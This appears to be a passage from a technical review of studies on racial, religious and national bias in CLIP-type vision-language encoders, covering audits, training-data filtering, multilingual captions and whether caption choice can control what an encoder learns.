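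The result for "terrorist" is the best supported in these audits. It appears in both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, which were trained on different data, and in tests on both FairFace and MMBias. Goh and colleagues used pictures of words to find the same association inside an earlier version of CLIP.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. It had less gender bias than the other three models but the most racial bias. It also associated Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" more strongly than the original CLIP did. The team concludes that reducing one bias can increase another. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alteration, because DebiasCLIP divides pictures into 16-pixel patches and the original they tested uses 32-pixel patches. In image-only encoders, changing only the patch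 size has reversed the sign of the result on some association tests.

### Traits and countries

In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested ALIP, LaCLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, all trained with captions. They gave each model FairFace pictures and prompts that combined a character trait with a country, such as "A talented person from Kenya". For each racial group, they recorded which country the model chose most often from a list of eight to ten countries for that group.

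BLIP-2 gave the most extreme answers. For South Asian faces, it chose Bhutan 82.6% of the time when the trait was "honest" and 98.9% when it was "lazy". For Middle Eastern faces, it chose Jordan 98.6% of the time for "honest" and 98.4% for "dangerous". Since it chose the same country for good and bad traits, these answers can't be a stereotype about honesty or danger. Most likely, the prompts that mention Bhutan lie slightly closer to South Asian faces than the other prompts do. A tiny difference is enough to make the model choose the same country nearly every time, just as a small change in the "White" label would move the point at which the label switches in the blended faces.

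Madasu and colleagues tested six good traits and six bad ones on four models, giving 24 combinations of model and trait for each group. India was the most common choice for South Asian faces in none of the good-trait combinations and in seven of the bad-trait ones, such as "lazy" in OpenCLIP and "criminal" in LaCLIP. This looks like a genuine stereotype, though seven out of 24 is not a uniform pattern. The faces were the same for every trait, so the change from "smart" to "lazy" can only have come from the text.

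The models rarely produced the same country. The country associated with "smart" White people was Russia in ALIP, Brazil in OpenCLIP, and Ukraine in both LaCLIP and BLIP-2. An association with a particular country is therefore likely to be specific to the model. None of the audits described here tested SigLIP 2, so their figures may not apply to it.

### Which encoder holds the association

Most of these tests compare a picture's embedding with a text's, so the result depends on both encoders. The association test makes this easy to see. Because CLIP's embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity of two of them is just their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries). The difference between the two groups' averages, which is the top half of the formula for $d$, then simplifies to

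$$(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) \cdot (\bar{a} - \bar{b})$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average embeddings of the two groups' pictures, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average embeddings of the pleasant and unpleasant words. The first bracket comes only from the image encoder and the second only from the text encoder. The result is large when the two differences are large and point along the same line.

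Suppose an image encoder separates pictures of mosques from pictures of churches, as any good encoder should. If the text encoder places unpleasant words in the direction of the mosques, the test will show a strong bias against Muslims, even though the image encoder contributes only a harmless distinction between buildings and may have no concept of unpleasantness. Because CLIP trains both encoders together, there is no obvious way to tell which one the bias comes from.

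Some results do suggest whether a bias comes from the text or the image encoder. The failure to recognise White faces looks like a problem with the text label, because the image embeddings contain enough information to identify them. Accuracy on White faces rose from 58.3% to 93.4% when OpenAI trained a linear classifier on those embeddings instead of using text labels. The switch to India for bad traits also comes from the text. However, the MMBias tests that compare pictures with pictures show an association within the image encoder.

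Janghorbani and de Melo reduced the bias by deleting 54 entries, about a tenth of the total, from both the picture and the text embeddings. The effect size for Muslims and Christians fell from 1.72 to 0.57, while accuracy on a standard set of object pictures fell by only 1.3 points. This doesn't help to locate the bias, because they deleted the same entries from both embeddings and chose entries whose deletion lowered the bias score.

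Finding an association in CLIP's image encoder doesn't show that captions caused it, and none of these audits included an encoder trained without captions. Steed and Caliskan found that image-only encoders also place Arab-Muslims closer to unpleasant pictures, but they used only ten pictures per group. MMBias has 250 per group and its own pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so running it on DINOv2 would be a far stronger test and would need no new data. If DINOv2 scored close to CLIP's 1.61 for Muslims and Christians, the most likely cause would be the content of the test pictures or something both encoders learned from images. A score near zero would suggest that CLIP's association came from its captions or its training pictures.

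In Meta's test of DINOv2, nobody received a non-human label. That result can't be compared with OpenAI's audit of CLIP or serve as its missing control, because Meta's classifier could choose from hundreds of categories, while OpenAI's audit limited CLIP to 21 labels, a third of them offensive.

A control for the word "terrorist" is harder to arrange because it would need the text add-on dino.txt. An audit could keep DINOv2 frozen, train only the add-on on captions, and repeat the search for "terrorist". If Middle Eastern men came up as often as they do with CLIP, this would show that a strong association can arise without captions influencing the original image encoder. The add-on would have learned the association from captions, using visual differences that DINOv2 had already learned.

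### Objections about prompts and race labels

Most of these researchers acknowledge that different prompts could give different results. Wolfe and Caliskan used the template "a photo of a…" because OpenAI recommends it, and Hamidieh and colleagues used only short captions. One reply is that the exact prompt doesn't matter for safety, because if an ordinary search for "terrorist" returns mostly Middle Eastern men, it does harm even when a more carefully worded search would avoid it.

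That is a good argument for fixing the product, but a general claim about what CLIP has learned should rest on a result that holds for many reasonable wordings. The association with "terrorist" has appeared with several word lists and in several models. The study of hypodescent used one template and one version of CLIP, and its result could change with a small shift in one label.

FairFace's race categories have also drawn criticism, including from people who use them. Paid online workers assigned the labels by looking at the pictures, and the seven categories leave out many groups and hide differences within others. Hamidieh and colleagues defend using FairFace because it is one of the few large face datasets balanced by race and makes their results comparable with earlier work.

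Perceived race is arguably the right thing to measure when the concern is discrimination, because a system that receives only a photograph also responds to how someone looks. But it makes CLIP's association between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces harder to measure. Girrbach and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about who is White, Latino or Middle Eastern. If FairFace's annotators relied on beards or headscarves, the "Middle Eastern" group would contain a larger share of people who fit the stereotype than the real population does, and the association would look stronger than it is. The Chicago portraits avoid this problem because the volunteers reported their own race, but that database has no Middle Eastern category. With standard portraits of people from the Middle East who stated their own ethnicity and religion, researchers could test the association without relying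 on annotators' guesses.

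## How the choice of captions and filters changes the associations

Most audits of CLIP covered one model or a few. Developers have since released well over a hundred models of the same type, trained on different collections of captioned pictures, so researchers can check which collections go with stronger associations. All of these models learned from captions, so comparing them can show only whether the choice of captions matters, not what effect training on captions has in the first place.

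### Comparing 131 models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-type models. The models covered 55 architectures and 26 training sets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. Every test compared how close two groups were to pleasant and unpleasant things. The groups were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European and African Americans, women and men, or young and old people. The tests used either pictures or text for the groups and for the pleasant and unpleasant things, in all four combinations. No test concerned nationality or religion.

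They then fitted a regression to predict the effect size *d* from a model's training set, architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs. Only the training set had a significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, the later version of Conceptual Captions, whose makers replaced people's names with a general term. Compared with CC12M, *d* was 0.61 higher for DFN, a collection that a neural network selected for quality, and 0.31 to 0.40 higher for seven other large collections, including LAION (0.33) and OpenAI's own (0.35).

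Ghate and colleagues conclude that selecting data for performance tends to strengthen bias. DFN supports this, but the results for the other large collections are too similar to add much evidence. The low result for CC12M is hard to interpret. The only other collection with similarly low bias, a set of 15 million Flickr pictures, is also among the smallest. Models trained on so few pairs are weak, so they may show less bias because they have learned less of everything, rather than because someone removed the names. The regression includes the number of pairs, but it can't easily separate the effect of size from that of source because each source comes in only a few sizes.

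What the team counts as bias also affects the average *d*. Eight of their 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. A model that places flowers closer than insects to pleasant pictures raises the average, even though most people would agree with that association.

The same problem affects their finding that bias rises with performance. They compared *d* with each model's accuracy on a suite of 35 tasks and report correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. The high values all come from the harmless tests (0.44 to 0.82). For race, the correlation was 0.35 when both groups and attributes were pictures, and it wasn't significant in the other combinations. For gender, two correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), because more accurate models placed men relatively closer to pleasant things. So more accurate models don't consistently have stronger social biases, although they tend to in the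 version of the race test that involves only the image encoder.

### Who appears with crime words

To explain why one collection leads to stronger associations than another, researchers need to know who appears in its pictures and which words accompany them. Girrbach and colleagues measured this for LAION-400M. They ran a person detector on the whole collection and discarded anyone whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels on a side, which left about 200 million people in 108 million pictures. Their classifiers labelled about 28% of all people detected as White, roughly four times the share labelled as Black, the second-largest group.

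The team then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share there with its share in the whole collection:

| Group | Change in share among crime captions |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If the classifier labelled 3% of the people in the collection as Middle Eastern (an invented figure), an increase of 206% would mean about 9% of those whose pictures have crime captions. The figures don't separate suspects from victims, police officers or bystanders. This matters for judging the captions, but much less for predicting what CLIP learns, because its training also pairs the whole picture with the whole caption.

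Captions of Middle Eastern people were the most negative overall. Excluding neutral captions, 40% were negative on a standard word-based sentiment score. This fits the strong association between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" in OpenCLIP, which was trained on a larger LAION collection.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics most typical of each group. These included Islam, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. This evidence is weaker because the topics come from descriptions that a multimodal model wrote for each person, not from the original captions. If that model tends to mention Islam when it describes a headscarf, the topic partly reflects the model.

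### How much the counts predict

The team then tested whether such counts predict a model's gender associations. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

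A straight line explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. The fit was best for pictures from LAION itself and worst for a set of faces. The team found the same pattern across 12 CLIP models. This is roughly what the linear model by Xue and colleagues predicts, since in that model the link between a picture and a caption depends on how often their features occur together.

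These percentages measure how well the counts predict which words lean towards women, not how strongly they lean. A straight line would fit the associations of a model that doubled every imbalance in its data just as well as those of a model that copied each one exactly. The result therefore does not show that 60% to 70% of the bias comes from the data and the rest from the model.

No comparable figure exists for race or ethnicity. The team tried to produce one, but the results were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who weren't White had captions with the necessary words. The captions and the audits both show an association between Middle Eastern people and crime, which makes a causal link likely. But nobody has shown how much removing the crime captions would weaken a model's association.

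### Impressions of faces

Some associations concern traits that no photograph shows. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) used 1,004 computer-generated faces that people had rated on 34 attributes, from age and ethnicity to trustworthiness. For each face, they calculated how much closer it lay to one description ("a photo of someone who is trustworthy") than to its opposite. They ranked the faces by this score and compared the ranking with people's ratings.

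Across 43 CLIP models, the more people agreed about an attribute, the closer the models came to people's ratings of it (a correlation of 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family). If everyone judges a face the same way, their captions presumably agree too, which gives the model a consistent signal. Some of this is simple perception, since people and models can both tell whether a face is smiling.

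Twenty-seven of the models differed systematically in architecture, length of training and number of different LAION pairs. These are the average correlations with people's ratings:

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
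| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Godly | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Most ethnic labels came close to people's judgements with 400 million pairs and improved little after that. The result for "White" hardly differs from chance, which fits the earlier finding that captions and models don't mention White people's race. That finding doesn't explain the low figures for "Black", which also surprised Wolfe and colleagues. "Godly", the only attribute related to religion, shows no clear trend and isn't about any particular faith.

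The models matched people's impressions of which faces look trustworthy only when trained on two billion image-caption pairs. Wolfe and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn subtler prejudices from larger collections. There may be a simpler explanation. In one of the models trained on the most data, faces that scored as trustworthy also tended to score as happy, so the model may be responding mainly to smiles, as people partly do.

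The length of training and the size of the network had no detectable effect, so the difference came from the number of different pairs. Ghate and colleagues found no effect of the number of pairs, but they compared many collections on tests of pleasantness, while Wolfe and colleagues compared LAION collections on impressions of faces. *Data Matters Most* (2025) also found that bias grew when the LAION collection grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. It found that a larger encoder had less gender skew when trained on OpenAI's data, but more gender and racial skew when trained on LAION. Averaging over many collections could easily hide such opposite effects.

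### Filtering captions with CLIP

LAION and DataComp both used OpenAI's CLIP to select image-caption pairs from a much larger crawl of the web. CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and the filter discards pairs that fall below a threshold. LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3, while DataComp kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the crawl behind DataComp, and checked which ones passed. About 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. Since 30% passed overall, only about 20% of the captions in other languages can have passed. English captions therefore rose from 35.5% of the collection to about 57%. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions.

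Pictures from websites with non-Western country domains also passed the filter less often. The gap was smaller among English captions alone, but it remained in some comparisons. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities had particularly low pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of the data from groups that were already rare.

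Faces didn't follow that pattern. When the team sorted about 5,500 faces by their similarity to portraits of people who had stated their race, the filter removed Asian faces most often, followed by White, Latino and Black faces. White faces made up two-thirds of the sample but did not have the highest pass rate. The team cautions that the filter may not have caused these differences, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

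The filter can affect associations as well as representation. Suppose two news photographs are both captioned "terrorism suspect", and one shows a Middle Eastern man and the other a White man. If CLIP already associates the phrase with Middle Eastern faces, it might score the match between photograph and caption at 0.31 for the first and 0.29 for the second. With a threshold of 0.3, only the first would enter the collection, and a model trained on that collection would learn from a sample in which the stereotype is more common than on the web.

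Hong and colleagues found something similar for gender. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned men than women. They didn't run this comparison for ethnicity and crime, but the possibility of a similar effect weakens one argument from the audits, that the association with "terrorist" seemed more general because it appeared in both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. OpenAI's CLIP had filtered OpenCLIP's training pairs, so the two models aren't fully independent.

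### Different biases in pictures and text

CLIP's image and text encoders have different biases, which suggests that captions don't simply copy their associations into the image encoder. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran six types of association test on each encoder separately. The image encoder associated men with careers and women with family. The text encoder had no reliable association of that kind, but it had significant ones for race and for gender and science.

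On its own, this is weak evidence. The picture tests are based on those of Steed and Caliskan, which had few pictures per group, and the team counted results as significant up to *p* = 0.1. An association that is significant in only one of the two encoders may still exist in both. Ghate and colleagues provide better evidence. On average across their 131 models, pictures of older people were closer to pleasant things than pictures of younger people were, while in text the opposite was true.

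CLIP's loss allows such differences because it only ever compares pictures with captions. Split a picture's embedding into two parts, $z = u + v$, where $u$ lies in the directions that captions use and $v$ is at right angles to every caption. For a caption $t$ and a second picture $z' = u' + v'$,

$$z \cdot t = u \cdot t, \qquad z \cdot z' = u \cdot u' + v \cdot v'$$

The part $v$ of a picture's embedding affects how similar the picture is to other pictures, but it affects how well the picture matches a caption only by taking up some of the embedding's fixed length. It might hold brightness or background, which captions seldom mention. A test that compares pictures only with each other will therefore include differences in $v$ that a test of pictures against words leaves out.

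Captions can therefore shape the image encoder without being the only source of its associations. The image and text encoders don't always disagree. In the MMBias audit, Muslims came out less favourably than Christians whether the test used pictures, text or both. But a developer who edits the embeddings can't assume that one correction will suit both encoders. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier methods, which often corrected only one encoder, reduced bias but considerably worsened the match between pictures and their captions.

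### English-only captions

Many developers train only on English captions, either by choice or because the filter favours them. In the English captions that Basu and colleagues studied, countries with larger economies tended to have more pictures (a correlation of 0.82).

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how English-only training affects the encoder. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's collection of web pictures paired with captions: only the pairs with English captions, the pairs in all languages, and the pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version to measure the effect of chance, and each model processed 10 billion pairs.

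| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Country of an everyday object (GeoDE) | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| Country of a home (Dollar Street) | 24.4% | 30.1% | 29.2% |

The differences are by far the largest in the last two rows, which give results for linear probes on the image encoder, trained with up to 25 labelled pictures per country. Adding the other languages raised accuracy on GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects photographed around the world, by almost 14 points. The English-only models also tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower.

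The second and third versions contain the same pictures and differ only in the language of the captions. Translating the captions into English improved landmark naming by 3.3 points, probably because the test uses English names, but made almost no difference to the country probes. So the image encoder learned about as much from "a market in Lima" as from the Spanish original, and the damage from English-only training comes from the image-caption pairs it leaves out.

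Those pairs include both pictures and captions, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the gain. Training image-only encoders on the same two sets of pictures would help answer that. If those encoders showed the same 14-point gain on GeoDE, the extra pictures alone could explain the result.

The data a model trains on last also has a large effect. When Pouget and colleagues trained on translated captions and switched to English-only pairs for the final sixth of training, more than half of the gain on landmarks disappeared, leaving accuracy at 45.9%, while ImageNet accuracy returned to 70.3%. A model that started with English-only pairs and used the full collection for the last third of its training reached 49.2% on landmarks, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.4%. By that landmark figure, later training on global data can make up for an English-only start, at least for landmarks,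 if it lasts long enough, although Pouget and colleagues warn that it doesn't.

Translation can also help captions in other languages pass a filter. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compares two CLIP models, each trained on the 30% of pairs that scored highest in a filter. For one model, the researchers translated every caption into English before filtering. That model was 4.2 points more accurate on average at recognising objects in GeoDE, and 5.5 points more accurate on pictures from Africa.

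### One hundred billion pairs

A developer could also filter very little. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion pairs in many languages and removed only harmful pictures, personal information and pictures that overlapped with the tests. They trained models on the full collection and on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so training on the smaller samples repeated each pair more often, and any difference between the models must come from the variety of the pairs.

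Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-caption pairs raised the largest model's ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%. Its accuracy at identifying where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, with ten labelled examples per place, rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. For GeoDE countries, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 52.4%. A collection must be large to include many examples of anything rare. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the collection, so a billion pairs would include only about 360,000 in that language.

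Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion English image-caption pairs and compared them with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. Training on the filtered set gave better results on Western benchmarks such as ImageNet but worse results on the cultural tests. Since both sets were in English, the loss can't come from language alone.

Increasing the share of rare languages had the opposite effect. When the team raised seven of them, including Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, from less than 1% of the training data to 7%, results improved for those languages and on the cultural tests, but fell slightly for common languages. The team notes that this agrees with results from Meta CLIP 2, a 2025 method for training on captions from around the world. Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025) is also multilingual, so findings about English-only encoders may not hold for it.

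More varied captions did not reduce the stereotypes that Wang and colleagues measured. Models made to label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female" picked "male" about 85% of the time, whether they were trained on 1 billion image-caption pairs or 100 billion. Their associations between gender and occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager", didn't weaken either. An encoder can evidently become much better at recognising countries while remaining just as biased about people. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pouget and colleagues tested associations with ethnicity or religion, so it is unknown whether multilingual captions would weaken the link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist".

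## Choosing the type of supervision as a means of control

If captions teach an image encoder about countries and religions, a developer might try to control what it learns by choosing its captions. The developer would withhold captions that name a concept such as *Brazilian* or *Muslim* to keep the encoder from learning it, or supply them to teach it.

A developer can train an encoder without captions, as Meta did with DINOv2, or filter only the words for countries, ethnic groups or religions out of the captions. No published study appears to have tried such a filter, so nearly all the evidence comes from encoders trained on pictures alone.

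### The case for the proposal

The best evidence for the proposal is still that Stevens and colleagues found features for Brazil, Germany and the United States in CLIP and nothing comparable in DINOv2. CLIP's loss function gives a reason to expect this difference. In the idealised model of Cai and colleagues, a factor that captions always omit disappears from the embeddings. Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) make a similar claim about real encoders in *CLIP-Lite*. They trained a variant of CLIP on 118,000 pictures with five captions each, and write that such an encoder learns only the concepts mentioned in its captions.

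The proposal is also easy to carry out. Developers delete words from a text file, and nobody has to label the people in the pictures by race or religion, as some debiasing methods require. Because this happens before training, developers don't have to find the concept inside a trained network, where it may be spread over many neurons.

Some evidence supports the other half of the proposal, which is to add a concept by supplying captions. Pouget and colleagues improved their encoders' recognition of countries by adding image-caption pairs with captions in other languages, although this added new images as well as new text.

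### What withholding captions achieves

Training on pictures alone may well keep the concept of Brazil out of an encoder in the sense that the encoder has no dedicated feature for it, although the evidence is a handful of examples. This has little practical value by itself, because a system built on an encoder uses whole embeddings and can respond to Brazil without a separate Brazil feature.

Training an encoder without captions does not prevent people from identifying the country from its embeddings. Astruc and colleagues could identify the country of street photographs better from the embeddings of DINOv2, which was trained without captions, than from those of one CLIP model. The pictures themselves contain clues to the country, and image-only training rewards an encoder for representing much of what distinguishes one picture from another.

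Filtering captions would probably fail too. The caption "a woman in a sari outside a temple" names no country or religion, but training on it teaches CLIP to represent saris and temples, and a classifier could use these to predict the country and religion. The developer could also delete "sari" and "temple", and then "curry" and "marigolds", but each deletion would remove something useful.

Withholding captions doesn't reliably prevent biased associations either. Every image-only encoder that two teams tested placed Arab-Muslims closer to unpleasant pictures, though the tests used only ten pictures per group. An image encoder without a text encoder can't match a face with the word "terrorist", which is an advantage over CLIP, but only until someone connects the image encoder to text.

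### Recovering a concept from labelled pictures

Suppose that a developer trains an encoder without captions and a customer wants it to tell Brazilian streets from Peruvian ones. The customer can take $n$ labelled pictures from each country, average their embeddings, and assign each new picture to the nearer average. Let $D$ be the distance between the two countries' true averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scatter around them in any one direction. If an embedding has $m$ numbers, the accuracy is roughly

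$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D/2}{\sqrt{1 + 2m/(nD^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. The formula assumes bell-shaped scatter of the same size in every direction, which isn't true of real embeddings, but it shows how prominence and labels trade off. These are the results for embeddings of 768 numbers:

| Labelled pictures per country | Prominent concept ($D = 4$) | Less prominent concept ($D = 2$) |
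|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 56% |
| 100 | 92% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 84% |

100 pictures per country give a worse result for the less prominent concept than 10 do for the prominent one. If captions mainly make countries more prominent, recovering the concept from an encoder trained without them takes more labelled pictures but is still possible. This would explain why image-only encoders did much worse than captioned ones with the few thousand labelled photographs that Locatelli and colleagues used, but came close with the millions that Astruc and colleagues used.

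Country labels are very easy to get because many photographs carry GPS coordinates. Labels for religion and ethnicity are harder to get because someone has to ask people or guess. Withholding captions may therefore give slightly more protection for religion and ethnicity, but only against people who can't get the labels.

### Attaching a language model

Developers of most multimodal language models introduce a new set of captions after the image encoder has been trained. In the Tiny-LLaVA method, for example, a developer can freeze the image encoder and the language model and train only a small network between them. That network learns first from 558,000 captioned pictures, and then from questions and answers about pictures. Some of the captions come from LAION, where they often name countries.

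The language model has also learned from text that Rio is in Brazil and that Muslims celebrate Eid. If the encoder gives pictures of Rio recognisably different numbers from pictures of Lima, the connecting network can learn to pass that difference to the language model, which supplies the name. To keep the concept out of the finished system, the developer would also have to filter the captions used to train the connecting network, and would still have to deal with what the language model learned from text.

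Zhao and colleagues show how much cultural knowledge is in the language model. They used about 10,000 questions about pictures, sorted by country and language but all asked in English. With half of the questions, they measured how often each neuron in the language model was active for each culture, and scored the neuron by the gap between its highest and second-highest rates. They then switched off the 1% of neurons that scored highest for a culture and tested the model on the other half of the questions.

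| Model | Change on the same culture | Average change on other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 points | −0.64 points |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 points | −0.72 points |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 points | −0.63 points |

Switching off a random 1% of neurons lowered Qwen's score by only 0.19 points, so the selected neurons in Qwen and Pangea clearly matter for particular cultures. The effect in LLaVA is too small to support much of a conclusion.

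Even Qwen, whose median accuracy across cultures was about 60% before the change, lost only 5.5 points, so it still answered most of the same questions correctly. Some of these neurons may also respond to the question rather than the picture. For example, a question about an Indian sweet lists Indian festivals as possible answers, and those names could activate a neuron for India regardless of the encoder's output.

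### Whether an encoder's bias carries over

A developer might choose an encoder for its weaker associations, without expecting it to lack the concept. This helps only if bias in the encoder leads to bias in the product, and two studies from 2025 seem to disagree on whether it does.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, from June, tested two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2 without further training. In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 portraits from each of six groups, such as Black women, and measured how much closer each portrait lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 words closest to each portrait from a list of about 20,000 and averaged how positive people consider those words. When portraits lay closer to the negative words, the words retrieved for them also tended to be more negative. The correlation averaged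 0.83 across 114 analyses of this general kind.

A high correlation is partly built into this design, because both measurements apply cosine similarity to the same embeddings. According to the paper, the link is not automatic, since the correlation varied between groups and fell to 0.51 for phrases about Asian men in one BLIP-2 test. That is a fair point, but the study mainly confirms that when a product searches with the embeddings directly, their associations affect the results users see.

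In *From Global to Local* (August 2025), Ramos, Hirota and colleagues added a training stage. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each to the same frozen language model, using the Tiny-LLaVA method and identical training data, then tested whether the more biased encoders produced multimodal models that were more biased when answering questions and writing captions.

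None of the study's 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06), between ethnic bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the finished model. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But most of the correlations were weak, so a strong and general effect is unlikely.

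Ramos and colleagues think the encoders' differences disappear because the connecting network adapts every encoder to the same language model. As evidence, they calculated the similarity of every pair of pictures in each model and compared the lists of similarities between models. The average cosine similarity between lists rose from 0.940 before the training to 0.994 after.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cosine between two lists of large positive numbers is close to 1 almost regardless of their pattern. Suppose one model gives two pairs of pictures similarities of 0.90 and 0.95, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.90. The models rank the pairs in opposite orders, but the cosine between their lists is 0.9985. If the connecting network raised the language model's similarities for all pairs of pictures, the measure would rise even if the models still ranked the pairs differently.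 A correlation would be a better test because it subtracts each list's average first.

There is also evidence against complete convergence. When Liu and colleagues attached their matched CLIP and DINO encoders to language models, the two encoders' scores at reading text still differed by several points. All ten encoders in the August study were CLIP models, so it can't show what would happen to the larger differences between encoders trained with and without captions.

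The two studies are compatible because the June study compared pictures within a model that had no further training, while the August study compared models after more training. A less biased encoder should therefore improve a photo search that uses its embeddings directly, but it may do little for a chatbot. Neither study tested nationality or religion.

Choosing the less biased encoder is also hard because a model's bias can vary with the kind of picture. Ramos and colleagues divided their test pictures into five groups by content and found that the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The models ranked in roughly the same order as on the full set in only one group, watermarked photographs. A developer who chooses by the overall score could therefore pick the most biased encoder for the pictures their product handles.

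### Using DINOv2 to check CLIP

Researchers can use the choice of supervision to check a measurement, even if it doesn't remove a concept. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) did this in *SoS*, a study of whether image generators follow the meaning of a prompt or the language it is written in. For example, a request in Finnish for a photo of a German person might produce either someone who looks German or a snowy forest.

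They wrote prompts for 171 cultural identities, had native speakers translate them from English into 13 other languages, and gave them to seven generators. To score a picture with embedding $e$, they compared it with two averages. One, $g$, is the average embedding of all pictures generated for the same identity (German), in any language. The other, $l$, is the average for all pictures generated from prompts in the same language (Finnish), for any identity. The score is

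$$\cos(g, e) - \cos(l, e)$$

and a negative value means that the picture follows the language more than the meaning.

The main results used a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. With this model, six of the seven generators tended strongly to follow the language in at least two languages. But CLIP learned from mostly English text, so its image embeddings might represent some cultures better than others, which could distort the scores. Holtermann and colleagues therefore recalculated everything with SigLIP and with DINOv2, which learned without captions. The sizes of the scores changed, but the team reports the same patterns by language and generator.

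This agreement is good evidence that the results don't depend on CLIP's captions. The team shows it in heatmaps, and a number for how closely the scores match would make the evidence stronger. They compared the scores with human judgements only for the CLIP version. Its score agreed with people 79.1% of the time, excluding English prompts, where it worked less well.

The check is also evidence against the control proposal. DINOv2's embeddings evidently differed enough between "German" and "Finnish" pictures to produce the same patterns as CLIP's. The researchers supplied the names by averaging 882 labelled pictures for each identity, the recovery method described above. But the differences may have been crude. Generators produced saris for Hindi prompts and snow for Finnish ones, and the colours also varied with the language, so an encoder could tell many of these pictures apart without representing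 culture more deeply.

### Training without pictures of people

Developers can also control what an encoder learns by choosing the pictures. For an image-only encoder this is the more direct method, since there are no captions to change. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a training set without any people. They started with 100 million Flickr uploads, kept those with a permissive licence, and used automatic detectors to discard pictures containing faces or bodies. They then limited each photographer to 80 pictures and paid annotators to check the rest, which left about 1.4 million.

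The team trained the image-only method MoCo-v2 on PASS, on ImageNet, and on ImageNet with the people removed. The first three columns below are linear-probe accuracies, and the last two are precision scores after further training of the whole network on pictures that include people:

| Training pictures | ImageNet | Scenes | Flowers | Detecting people | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.5 | 50.1 | 90.2 | 55.5 | 65.0 |
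| ImageNet without people | 65.6 | 50.6 | 90.3 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| PASS | 59.5 | 52.8 | 89.2 | 55.5 | 64.9 |

The 8-point loss on ImageNet overstates the effect of removing people, because the other two encoders were trained on ImageNet itself. Asano and colleagues also built a Flickr dataset in the same way but without filtering out people, who appeared in 57% of its pictures. An encoder trained on it scored 59.7% on ImageNet, only 0.2 points more than with PASS, so removing people lowers accuracy only slightly on these tasks.

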